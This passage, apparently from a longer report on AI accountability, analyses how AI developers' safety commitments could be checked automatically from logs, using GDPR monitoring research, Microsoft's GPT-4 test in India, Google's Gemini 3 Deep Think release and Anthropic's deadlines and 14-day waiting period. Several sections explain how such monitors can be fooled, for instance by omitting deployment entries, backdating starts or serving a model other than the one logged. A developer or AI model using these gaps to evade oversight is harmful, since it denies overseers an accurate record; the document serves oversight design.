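*Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), the project's conference paper, reports tests of the procedure on simulated logs. In a 15-megabyte log, checking one disclosure against all 84 clauses took 0.12 seconds on average, according to *Privacy through Accountability*. The procedure is therefore fast, but simulated logs can't show how often real hospitals leave out the entries that the clauses need.

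### The GDPR on a real log

In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois tested a real log using MonPoly, a program that takes a formula and a log and lists every entry at which the formula fails. They first sorted the regulation's 99 articles by whether a program could check them.

| Provisions | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, 6(2–4), 23, 51–84, 92–99 | Left out | They concern member states, authorities and the legal framework |
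| 24–29, 31–50, 85–91 | Left out | They concern how the organisation is run, or special situations |
| Parts of 5, 7 and 13; 8, 10–12, 14, 16, 19, 20, 22, 30 | Left out | Someone has to interpret content, or the text names no system action |
| 5(1)(c), 5(1)(e) | Formula, but no monitoring | No finite log can refute them |
| 6(1), 7(3), 13(1), 15(1), 17(1–2), 18(1–2), 21(1) | Formula and monitoring | One observable action requires or forbids another |

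Article 6(1) is the centre of the regulation. An organisation may process personal data only with the person's consent or on another legal ground, such as a contract. For a person p and a class of data k, such as telephone numbers, the test is:

`∀p ∀k ∀t: Use(p, k, t) → ∃s (s ≤ t ∧ (Consent(p, k, s) ∨ Ground(p, k, s)))`

Ground means only that the organisation claimed a legal ground. Arfelt and colleagues write that they cannot verify whether the claim would hold up in court. They treat the right to erasure similarly. The article lists the circumstances in which a person can demand deletion, along with exceptions, but the formula leaves these out and only requires deletion within 30 days of a valid request. The article itself requires deletion "without undue delay". They took the 30 days from a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the regulation, which gives a limit of one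 month.

Under Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep data no longer than necessary. The researchers wrote this as "whoever collects data eventually deletes it", which is a liveness property, so no log can show a violation. For Article 5(1)(c), which limits collection to necessary data, they tried "whoever collects data eventually uses it". This has the further problem of failing organisations that had a good reason to collect the data. For example, an airline that asks for an emergency contact would fail whenever the flight landed safely.

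The log came from the Dreyer Foundation in Denmark, which gives grants to lawyers and architects. It covered 12,151 events and 587 applications from December 2013 to June 2015, before the GDPR applied. None of the entries recorded consent or legal grounds, so the researchers wrote a table mapping the log's entries to GDPR actions. "Application received" became consent, because applicants had to tick a consent box to submit the form. "Approve" became a legal ground for using the applicant's bank account number.

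MonPoly processed the log almost instantly and found 17 violations:

- In seven cases, an applicant's account number was in the system before the foundation had approved the grant.
- In one case, the foundation paid out money although the log contained no approval.
- Eight applicants withdrew, and the foundation never deleted their applications.
- In one case, the log recorded a payment after the application was complete and its data supposedly gone.

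Arfelt and colleagues say that, by the letter of the regulation, there were no false positives. This depends on the log being complete. The payment without an approval may mean that nobody approved the grant, or that somebody approved it but forgot to record it, and the log would be the same in either case.

The translation table can also hide violations. It turns "Notify (rejected)" into a deletion, on the assumption that the foundation deletes an application after telling the applicant about the rejection. If the staff sent the letter and kept the file, MonPoly would still count the file as deleted. The log also had no usable entries for some other rules. For example, it recorded no requests for access to data, so MonPoly could not detect a violation of the rule that the foundation must answer such requests within 30 days.

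### Errors in the translation

People wrote the formulas in both projects by hand, and small differences in wording can change a verdict. Arfelt and colleagues print two versions of the rule against using erased data. The version in the body of the paper forbids using the data after the person has requested deletion, while the version in the list of formulas forbids using it after the organisation has deleted it. If someone requests deletion on 1 June and the organisation deletes the data on 20 June, a use on 10 June breaks the first version but not the second. In the Dreyer log, only the second version detects a violation, because the applicant whose payment appeared too late had received the grant and had not asked for deletion.

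The formula for Article 21(1), the right to object, has a larger gap. It allows a use only if the organisation has claimed a legal ground and the person has not objected since. The article covers only processing based on certain grounds other than consent, but the formula doesn't mention consent. On the Dreyer log, it would flag every review of an application, because consent is the only basis recorded for those reviews.

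MonPoly would run any of these formulas without reporting an error. Language models could now draft such formulas quickly, but a fluent draft can have the same faults, and a reader may miss them. It helps to test each formula on small invented logs for which lawyers have already agreed on the verdict. A log with one consent and one review would have exposed the problem with Article 21(1). If a language model answered the subjective questions, its answers would be more opinions in the log, and someone would still have to decide how far to trust them.

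### Reducing the human share

Later research has tried to make these checks faster and more private. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, by Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, combines reduce's exhaustive search of a stored log with faster methods that check events as they arrive. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015) adapts the audit to encrypted logs, with low to moderate extra running time. This could interest an AI developer that wants outside checks without publishing every entry.

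Two other projects deal with the questions that human auditors must still answer. Datta and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns from past audits how often, and how widely, auditors should check subjective conditions on a limited budget. *Automating Audit with Policy Inference* describes a program that proposes new rules based on an auditor's decisions and applies each rule the auditor accepts to all later entries of the same kind. In a test with HIPAA and synthetic medical records, the program needed less help over time. Both methods depend on similar cases recurring.

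### From thousands of disclosures to one release

A safety framework governs far fewer events than a privacy law does. A hospital may disclose records thousands of times a year, while a developer may release a handful of major models. Arfelt and colleagues left out the GDPR's organisational duties, such as reporting data breaches, because "such actions do not happen at scale". Those duties are the ones most like the steps in a safety framework.

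Articles 33 and 35 of the GDPR are fairly easy to write as predicates. Article 33 gives an organisation 72 hours, where feasible, after learning of a breach to report it to the authorities, which is mostly a deadline rule. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before certain risky kinds of processing begin, which is an order rule once someone has decided that the processing is risky enough. Arfelt and colleagues had little reason to automate these checks because a human auditor can easily read a few records. The reason to automate them for AI developers would be that outsiders usually can't read the records at all.

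The method of reducing a rule to its open questions carries over well. Suppose Heron's framework allowed a release only after an approval and only if the remaining risk was acceptable. Given Heron's log, the program would confirm the approval and return one question about this release:

`Acceptable(7c1e, 17 April 10:00)`

If a complete log had no record of the approval, the verdict would be "violated" regardless of the risk. Simple steps are therefore worth logging even when the rule also contains terms that require judgment.

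The 80% figure for HIPAA means much less for an AI developer's safety framework. In a hospital, it measures how much work a program could take off the auditors. For Heron, the program decides one of the two conditions but leaves open the one that matters most for safety. That condition is also harder to settle, because a monitor has only the log, while HIPAA's auditors can ask the doctor and open the file. Arfelt and colleagues suggest that a human auditor could approve a company's general way of answering requests, and a program could then check that each answer went out. A developer has no comparable routine for deciding whether a new model's risk is acceptable, because the evidence and often the tests differ from one model to the next.

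Faulty formulas are also easier to notice when there are many events. If a test flagged all 587 grant applications, the auditors would suspect the test. If a test flags the only release of the year, the developer and its critics will disagree about whether the formula or the developer is at fault, and the log has no other cases that could show who is right.

However, a developer knows its few important decisions in advance, so it can specify before a release which entries its rules require, what each field means and who has to sign. The Dreyer log, by contrast, did not record consent, and the researchers could infer it from "Application received" only because they knew the form had a compulsory consent box.

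## Evaluation and approval before release: GPT-4 in India and Gemini 3 Deep Think

The most natural log test for an AI developer is the order rule already applied to Heron, which requires evaluation and approval before release. Checking it takes only a few log entries. Two disputes show how the rule applies to real releases. Microsoft reportedly gave users access to a model without first going to the board that was meant to review it. Google released a system that it first described as running on an old model and later on a new one.

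### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a 2023 document on its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. If OpenAI's models reached certain capability thresholds, the board was to review them "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". "Downstream deployment" presumably covers cases where Microsoft builds an OpenAI model into a product such as its search engine, Bing.

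In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The Indian newspaper Madhyamam summarised what it reported about India in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. By that account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without users' knowledge, against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance.

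Public evidence of a test had existed for years. In February 2023, the month Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that the company had tested the chatbot in India in November 2022 under the codename "Sidney", and that users had already complained about its behaviour. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* credited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with pointing this out. The complaints support the date of the test, but they do not show which model wrote the answers or whether a board had approved the test.

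As an order rule, the board's requirement is:

`∀m ∀t: Deploy(m, t) ∧ OverThreshold(m, t) → ∃s (s < t ∧ BoardApproval(m, s))`

The formula is stricter than Microsoft's description, which mentions a review but not its outcome. If the rule required only a review, the companies could comply and still deploy a model that the board had refused to approve. The same document says that the board had reviewed GPT-4, which is compatible with The New Yorker's account because the review could have taken place after the test in India. A presence rule, which checks only whether a review exists, would have missed the breach.

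A monitor would have needed three entries to find it:

| Entry | Signer | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | OpenAI's evaluators | Model hash, threshold reached |
| Board decision | The joint board | Model hash, outcome, permitted use |
| Deployment | Bing's engineers | Model hash, start time, country, number of users |

The deployment entry is the most likely to be missing. A team that bypasses the board has little reason to write an entry that reveals the bypass, and without that entry the log automatically satisfies the rule. It would be safer if Bing's servers wrote the entry whenever they began to use a new model.

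Complaints from users could partly replace a missing entry. Suppose someone in India complained about Sidney's answers on 25 November 2022, and somebody later established that Sidney was running on GPT-4. The test must have begun by 25 November. If the board first approved the model in December, the verdict is "violated", even though nobody knows when the test started. If the board approved it in October, the complaint doesn't show whether the rule was violated, because the test might have begun in September.

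### Whether a limited test is a deployment

Microsoft could have argued that a trial in one country was an experiment and that "deployment" meant the launch in February 2023. The formula can't resolve this because it includes Deploy as a type of entry but doesn't specify which events belong to that type, so somebody else has to decide.

Google has since defined the term for its own models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's safety framework, defines an external deployment as any release to people or organisations outside Google. A "low-risk" external deployment is small, private and restricted to particular groups, such as a few trusted testers. Google may skip its main capability assessment for such a release if the appropriate internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Under these definitions, the test in India would have been an external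 deployment, and hardly a private one, since the testers were ordinary users of a search engine. The definitions did not bind Microsoft, and they date from more than three years after the test.

Logging facts instead of labels can avoid most of the argument. A deployment entry could state how many people outside the company can use the model, whether they have signed a testing agreement and whether the public can join. The rule could then require approval before anyone without an agreement receives an answer from the model. This would cover the test in India, however small it was, and the board could still approve only a trial.

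### Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models spend more computation on a hard question. The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. Subscribers to the AI Ultra plan could use the update that day, and selected researchers and companies could apply for access through Google's programming interface. The announcement doesn't mention a safety evaluation. The accompanying methods note, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), covers only capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and physics.

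The framework then in force was version 3.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It promises a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need a further assessment if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". As an order rule for a version v:

`∀v ∀t: Release(v, t) ∧ (New(v) ∨ Material(v)) → ∃s (s < t ∧ Assessment(v, s))`

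The condition s < t is an interpretation. In version 3.0, the developer promises an assessment "for" the first external deployment, which version 3.1 changed to "prior to". "Before" is the natural reading of "for", because an assessment after the release would serve little purpose. However, version 3.0 also says that parts of the risk assessment take place both before and after deployment, so a developer in a dispute could argue that a later assessment was enough.

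The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to the group's account in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson said that Google had also carried out "additional safety evaluations", and that these had shown the launch to be safe. The group reporting these replies was also accusing Google of breaking its framework.

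A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, calls the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's results. Google DeepMind's current product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, says the mode is built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It labels the February system "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think" and lists the same 84.6%, next to 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own pages support the Midas Project's suspicion that subscribers had been using the new model for a week before Google announced it. If Gallagher quotes the first reply fairly, it was wrong or at best very imprecise.

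### Opposite verdicts on one release

Gemini 3.1 Pro has its own model card, a short public report on a model's abilities and safety tests. According to the card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), Google DeepMind ran a full evaluation under its framework, mostly in Deep Think mode. The model stayed below the alert thresholds for biological and other weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. These thresholds are somewhat below the capability levels that Google considers dangerous. In cybersecurity, the model reached the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the dangerous level. The card is dated only "February 2026" and doesn't say when the tests took place.

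The verdict on the release of 12 February depends on which model an evaluation has to cover and on how much of the record the monitor can read:

| Model that needs an evaluation | What the monitor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | The framework report of November 2025 | Satisfied |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A complete log with no evaluation of 3.1 Pro before 12 February | Violated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The published documents | Undetermined |

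The first row corresponds to Google's first reply. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) documents the earlier evaluation. The second row is hypothetical, because Google may well have tested 3.1 Pro before the update. The third describes what outsiders know. If Google had logged its "additional safety evaluations" with a model hash when it ran them, a monitor could have determined the order within minutes, but someone would still have had to decide whether those tests were the kind the framework calls for.

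It is unclear from Google's documents whether 3.1 Pro was a new model. The model card says that it is "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older card for its architecture and training data. The glossary in version 3.1 of the framework treats two versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. By that definition, 3.1 Pro may be the same model as Gemini 3 Pro. But this would not have released Google from its promise, because version 3.0 of the framework also covers later versions of a model with a material increase in performance.

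The increase was material by most readings. Comparing 84.6% with 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 exaggerates the new model's effect, since only the first score used Deep Think. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, so 46 of the 53.5 points appeared in the ordinary mode. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the February Deep Think scored 48.4% without tools and Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%. On MMMU-Pro, which tests image understanding, the scores were 81.5% and 81.0%. A monitor could check for a gain of ten points on ARC-AGI-2, but it can't check whether a gain is "material". A developer who could choose the benchmark afterwards might choose MMMU-Pro, where the gain was only half a point.

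Google had set a precedent six months earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports full evaluations of an earlier Deep Think "because of exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models Google had already tested. The earlier system had gained 13 points on Humanity's Last Exam, slightly more than the 11-point gain in February. In the tests, the model reached an early alert threshold for help with weapons, and Google added safeguards before releasing it. In November 2025, Google also gave the first Gemini 3 Deep Think to safety testers before subscribers, according to *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

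In April 2026 Google changed the condition. Version 3.0 explains that a material change in capabilities may undermine the reasons for regarding the risks as acceptable. Version 3.1 turns this explanation into a second requirement. A later version needs a new assessment only if it has a material increase and "we believe" that the increase could undermine those reasons:

`New(v) ∨ (Material(v) ∧ Believes(Google, Undermines(v)))`

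This expression replaces the bracket to the left of the arrow, and its extra condition means that the rule covers fewer releases. If Google does not hold the belief, a release satisfies the rule without an assessment, even after a jump of 50 points. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, says the change makes it clearer when the company reassesses new versions. The new text does describe the process in more detail, but less of it can be checked from a log.

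### Requiring the hashes to match

The obvious repair is to ignore names and compare weights. For a hash h, the rule becomes:

`∀h ∀t: Release(h, t) → ∃s (s < t ∧ Evaluation(h, s))`

Under this rule, the November evaluation would not count if the weights behind Deep Think on 12 February differed from those Google had tested, whether Google called the system Gemini 3 or 3.1.

But developers often test a model before they have finished it. Google DeepMind describes assessments "on various checkpoints or versions of a model". A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Thorough tests can take weeks, and engineers usually keep working on the model in the meantime.

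Suppose the developer of Heron prepares a successor, Heron 2:

| Date (2026) | Event | Model hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Evaluators begin full tests on a checkpoint | 3fa0 |
| 17 June | Engineers finish a round of training that reduces needless refusals | 81d6 |
| 22 June | Evaluators finish the full tests | 3fa0 |
| 24 June | Engineers compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run | c2b7 |
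| 26 June | Public release | c2b7 |

The verdict is "violated", because nobody evaluated c2b7. The developer could postpone the release and spend three weeks testing the final weights. If the testers then found a fault and the engineers fixed it with a little more training, the hash would change and the three weeks of testing would start again. Even saving identical weights in a different file format can change the hash.

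Such a rule would flag nearly every release by a developer that works this way. Outsiders would soon learn to ignore the alarms, including the one for a release that nobody had tested in any form. The developer could also comply by freezing the weights early and leaving known faults in place.

A matching hash can also be falsely reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting that improves problem-solving "at time of inference", while the model is answering. Someone can switch on such a setting without changing the model's weights, so an evaluation in the ordinary mode would have the right hash even if the new mode made the model much more capable. An entry therefore needs a second hash, computed from a file of settings such as the permitted amount of computation, the instructions given to the model and the filters around it.

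A developer also cannot always rely on testing only the most powerful setting. According to the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model performed considerably worse on cybersecurity tests with Deep Think than without it, for the same computing cost.

### A rule that tolerates some further training

A workable rule would let a tested checkpoint g vouch for a released model h if the two are close enough. The log would need the results of a full evaluation of g, an entry stating how much further training separates g from h, and a short set of automated tests on both:

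`∀h ∀t: Release(h, t) → ∃g ∃s ∃u (s < t ∧ u < t ∧ FullTest(g, s) ∧ Extra(g, h) ≤ 1% ∧ ShortTest(h, u) ∧ Score(h) ≤ Score(g) + 3)`

Extra(g, h) is the computation used to turn g into h, as a share of all the computation used to train g. If h does not descend from g, the condition is false. Score is the result of the short tests, from 0 to 100.

For Heron 2, g is 3fa0 and h is c2b7. If the extra training amounted to 0.4%, and the checkpoint scored 58 on the short tests and the released model scored 59, the developer complies with the rule. If the released model scored 66 instead, the developer would have to run the full tests again or go back to an earlier version. A developer that fully tests the final weights also complies, because g and h can be the same model.

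The short tests are necessary because a small amount of training can have large effects. For example, it can remove most of a model's refusals, so the tests should measure refusals as well as abilities. The two limits, 1% and three points, are arbitrary. Experts would have to set them for each kind of risk, but they would do so before the release, when nobody yet knows which limits will be convenient.

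The rule must compare each release with the last model that had a full evaluation. If each release only had to stay within three points of the one before, ten releases could add 30 points without a full evaluation. Google DeepMind avoids this in version 3.1 by measuring changes against the last checkpoint that had a full capability assessment. The company may also run "light-weight versions" of its danger tests on later checkpoints, so it already has most of what such a rule needs, but it hasn't published the limits.

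If ARC-AGI-2 had been the short test, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored 46 points higher than its predecessor, so the November 2025 evaluation could not have covered the new model, regardless of its name or how little extra training it had received. Google would have needed a full test of the new weights dated before 12 February.

All of this assumes that the hash in the log belongs to the model that users receive. Users can check this if they can download the model. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) proposes that publishers sign their models and put the signatures in a public log, so that users can confirm they have the same version as everyone else. Gemini's users receive only answers from Google's servers, so they cannot compute the model's hash. A developer of such a model could log the tested checkpoint as released and serve a different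 one, as long as the difference was too small for users to notice.

### Approval signatures

Approval is easier to log than evaluation because it is a single decision that a digital signature can represent directly. The signer's software uses a secret key to compute the signature from the exact content of the approval. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key was used to sign that content. The log's timestamp shows that the signature existed by that time, which the signature alone does not prove.

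The signature itself identifies only a key. Sigstore, the signing system that Meiklejohn and colleagues build on, ties a short-lived key to an online account that the signer has shown they control. Anyone who steals the account can sign as its owner. This is a real risk, because researchers mentioned in the same paper found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a site where people share models.

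The rule also has to specify whose signature counts. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think names the company's Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that made release decisions. Version 3.1 of the framework requires only that "the appropriate governance function" find the remaining risk acceptable before certain deployments. A monitor can't check this requirement unless the developer has logged a list of authorised signers beforehand, because it would have no way to tell that the council's signature counts and a product manager's doesn't.

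For a joint board, the rule could ask for one signature from each company:

`∀h ∀t: Release(h, t) → ∃r ∃s (r < t ∧ s < t ∧ Signed(Microsoft, h, r) ∧ Signed(OpenAI, h, s))`

If The New Yorker's account is right, OpenAI's signature would have been missing in November 2022. A log entry could also have recorded OpenAI's advice against the test, which would have made it hard for Microsoft to call the missing signature an oversight.

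As with Heron's approval, a signature does not show what the signer considered. Requiring the approval to contain the hashes of the documents behind it helps a little, because a monitor can then confirm that the evaluation report existed before the approval and that nobody has rewritten it since. A minimum interval between the report and the approval would also help. If a 200-page report enters the log at 15:50 and the approval follows at 16:00, the signer cannot have read the report in its final form. However, even a three-day interval would not show that anybody had read it.

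A named signature still has some value. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the signature on a web certificate as evidence that the authority cannot later disown. An executive who signs for a release likewise accepts responsibility for it, and investigators know whom to question if the release goes badly.

### Timing a release from outside

An order rule compares two times, and outsiders can check the later one when it is a public release. 9to5Google (2026), a technology news site, reported on 12 February that the new Deep Think was available, and every subscriber could confirm it. If Google had logged the release a week late, thousands of people could have contradicted the entry. Public release is also when a report on a new model is due under SB 53.

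Outsiders can date the product's release. During the week before Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro, subscribers knew that Deep Think had improved but had no direct way to find out which weights it used, though its benchmark scores were a strong hint. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-2, had verified its 84.6% score, so by release day an organisation outside Google had a record of what the system could do.

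The date of the evaluation has no comparable outside check. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before releasing it. Anyone could see that the model was public and the card was missing, but they had only Google's word that testing came first. A log would improve on this because Google could not backdate the log's acceptance of an entry. An entry accepted before the release would prove that Google had recorded the test by then, although the test date in the entry could still be false.

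Outsiders cannot check either date for internal use. Version 3.1 of Google's framework requires approval before "high-risk internal deployments", such as letting a model automate AI research or build the company's security systems. The first such use may involve a dozen employees and leave no trace that customers could notice. If Google approved the use on 10 May and logged its start as 12 May, the log would satisfy the order rule even if employees had really started on 3 May, and a monitor could not find this out. A later public release would show only that the model existed by then, not when employees began using it.

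## Deadlines: Anthropic's late evaluations and the duties in California and EU law

Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reported a small number of shortfalls in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024). Staff had finished one set of evaluations three days after the policy's deadline. In some evaluations, they had also left out standard techniques that might have raised the model's scores slightly. These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the model answers several times and the testers keep the best answer.

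The policy then called for evaluations at least every three months. As a deadline rule:

`∀t: Evaluation(t) → ∃u (t < u ≤ t + 3 months ∧ Evaluation(u))`

A monitor with the dates of two successive evaluations could have found the delay by subtracting one from the other. The rule should give the interval in days, because three calendar months can last from 89 to 92 days. Anthropic kept no public log, so outsiders learned of the delay only because the company reported it.

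The log would not have revealed the weak testing, because a score from a weak test looks like any other score. An evaluation entry could list the techniques used, but a monitor could fault a missing technique only if the rule named it. The original policy did name some specific requirements, such as spending 1% of compute on eliciting capabilities and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of ability. ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies, reproduces a longer version of the disclosure, in which Anthropic says its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that buffer.

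Anthropic said that the shortfalls posed minimal risk and that its staff had used the three extra days to improve the tests. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way of tracking compliance. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic made the policy more flexible in October 2024. It doubled the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It also replaced the 1% figure with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. The reasons are sensible, but unlike the 1% figure, the new requirement can't be checked from a log.

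### What Anthropic now promises by date

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its central document is the Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers of the company's models and of its safeguards. The main time limits are:

| Duty | Time limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report | 3 to 6 months | The previous Risk Report |
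| Analyse a riskier internal model | 30 days | Anthropic determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public |
| Analyse a more capable public model | At release | The release, if Anthropic determines that the model is significantly more capable |
| Send a Risk Report to outside reviewers, when a review is required | One week | Anthropic submits the report to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body |
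| Commission an outside review of procedures | About a year | The previous review |
| Publish a new version of the policy | No later than the day it takes effect | The effective date |

The first Risk Report came out in February 2026 and the second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The press was covering the second by 15 August, so it met the six-month limit if the first appeared on or after 15 February. That is likely, since the version of the policy that introduced these reports took effect on 24 February. The third is due by the middle of February 2027, and until then the verdict on it is undetermined. Read literally, "every 3-6 months" also forbids publishing a report two months after the last one, which cannot have been the intention.

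A report can be on time and still be wrong. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the company's August report disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict from the February report. The deadline rule treats the February and August reports alike.

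Anthropic also sets itself goals with fixed dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one, with a target date of 1 January 2027, to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. A fixed date doesn't depend on when an earlier event happened, so a monitor needs only the completion entry to check whether the deadline was met. Whether the method matched the outside participants is a matter of judgment, and Anthropic made that judgment itself by comparing the two sets of findings. The company says its roadmap goals are not hard commitments.

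### The event that starts the clock

Most deadlines run from an event, and the developer often decides when that event has happened. Anthropic's 30-day promise about internal models has this form:

`∀m ∀t: Determined(m, t) → ∃u (t ≤ u ≤ t + 30 days ∧ Analysis(m, u))`

Suppose the developer of Heron makes the same promise about Heron 3, a model it has not released:

| Date (2026) | Event | 30 days later |
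|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Employees begin to use Heron 3 for autonomous AI research | 1 October |
| 10 September | A test suggests greater risks than those of earlier models | 10 October |
| 15 October | The safety committee determines that the risks are significantly greater | 14 November |
| 10 November | The developer publishes its analysis | |

The verdict is "satisfied" because the deadline is counted from the committee's decision. It would be "violated" if the deadline were counted from the test result or the first use. If the committee never reached a decision, the deadline would never start and the developer could not break the rule, just as Heron's developer could not break a limit on harmful answers if it never measured them.

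The committee may have acted in good faith, since a surprising test result may be an error and repeating the test takes time. It also makes sense for a reporting deadline to run from discovery or determination, because nobody can report a problem they don't know about. However, outsiders can almost never tell when a company became sure of an event, though they can sometimes date the event itself.

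A second deadline can limit the delay. The rule could require a decision, whether yes or no, within 14 days of first use:

`∀m ∀t: FirstUse(m, t) → ∃u (t ≤ u ≤ t + 14 days ∧ Decision(m, u))`

The committee would then have had to decide by 15 September, and if it answered "yes", the analysis would have been due by 15 October. The committee could still have wrongly answered "no", but it would have had to sign that answer on a known date.

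### Amodei's 14-day wait

With a waiting period, the rule is broken when something happens too early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced one in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise word for word. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not apply it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". As a predicate:

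`∀m ∀t: Frontier(m) ∧ CapabilityUse(m, t) → ∃s (Trained(m, s) ∧ s + 14 days ≤ t)`

A log can refute this rule, because a single early use breaks it permanently. The developer gains if the waiting period starts early, whereas with a deadline such as the 30-day promise, it gains if the clock starts late.

The test needs three kinds of entry:

| Entry | Signer | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Training team | Model hash, stage completed |
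| Frontier finding | Evaluation team | Model hash, scores, model used for comparison |
| Use | The computing cluster, automatically | Model hash, time, project, purpose |

"Training" is the first word that someone has to interpret, because developers train a model in stages. They first pre-train it on a vast body of text, then run shorter rounds that shape its behaviour. Suppose that Heron 3's pre-training ended on 4 August, its later training on 21 August and a last small correction on 30 August. Its use in AI research began on 1 September, which is 28, 11 or 2 days after training ended, depending on which stage counts as the end. The verdict is "satisfied" only if training ended with pre-training.

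It is also unclear whether the frontier a model has to advance is the developer's own best model or the best model anywhere. Under the second reading, a company slightly behind a competitor would be exempt. "Aimed at" is even harder to apply because it concerns purpose. Amodei notes that Anthropic has for years used models to write code for filtering data and to make calculations on its chips more efficient. Both can lead to better models, and an employee who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training software may not think of it as capabilities research.

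Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had proposed a version that avoids some of these problems. No one could use a checkpoint inside the company, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the developer had filed its hash with an auditor. With ¬ for "not" and a wait of 14 days:

`∀h ∀t: Use(h, t) ∧ ¬SafetyTest(h, t) → ∃s (Filed(h, s) ∧ s + 14 days ≤ t)`

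The auditor's record fixes the starting date, and the developer no longer has to classify research by its purpose, only to separate safety testing from everything else. But even if the developer had filed a hash for Heron 3 on 4 August, the correction on 30 August would have required it to file a new one and wait until 13 September. annawang mentions counting from a "sufficiently similar" checkpoint instead, which would avoid the second wait but require someone to judge whether the checkpoints are similar enough.

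*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes requiring developers to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Anyone could then see when the 90 days began, but the model's first use in research would still happen inside the company, where outsiders can't see when it occurs. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They might be able to check when that first use occurred.

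Anthropic could easily drop its promise to wait. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, and version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy does not include the promise. A monitor that took its rules only from the policy would not check whether Anthropic kept it.

Keeping the promise might not achieve much. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that 14 days is well short of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for legislation, though he said Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 60-day and 14-day waits in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is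 only slightly worse. Häggström, who wants development to stop, estimates that the 14-day wait would cause an 84-day delay, assuming six more generations of models, and calls the offer inadequate.

### SB 53, duty by duty

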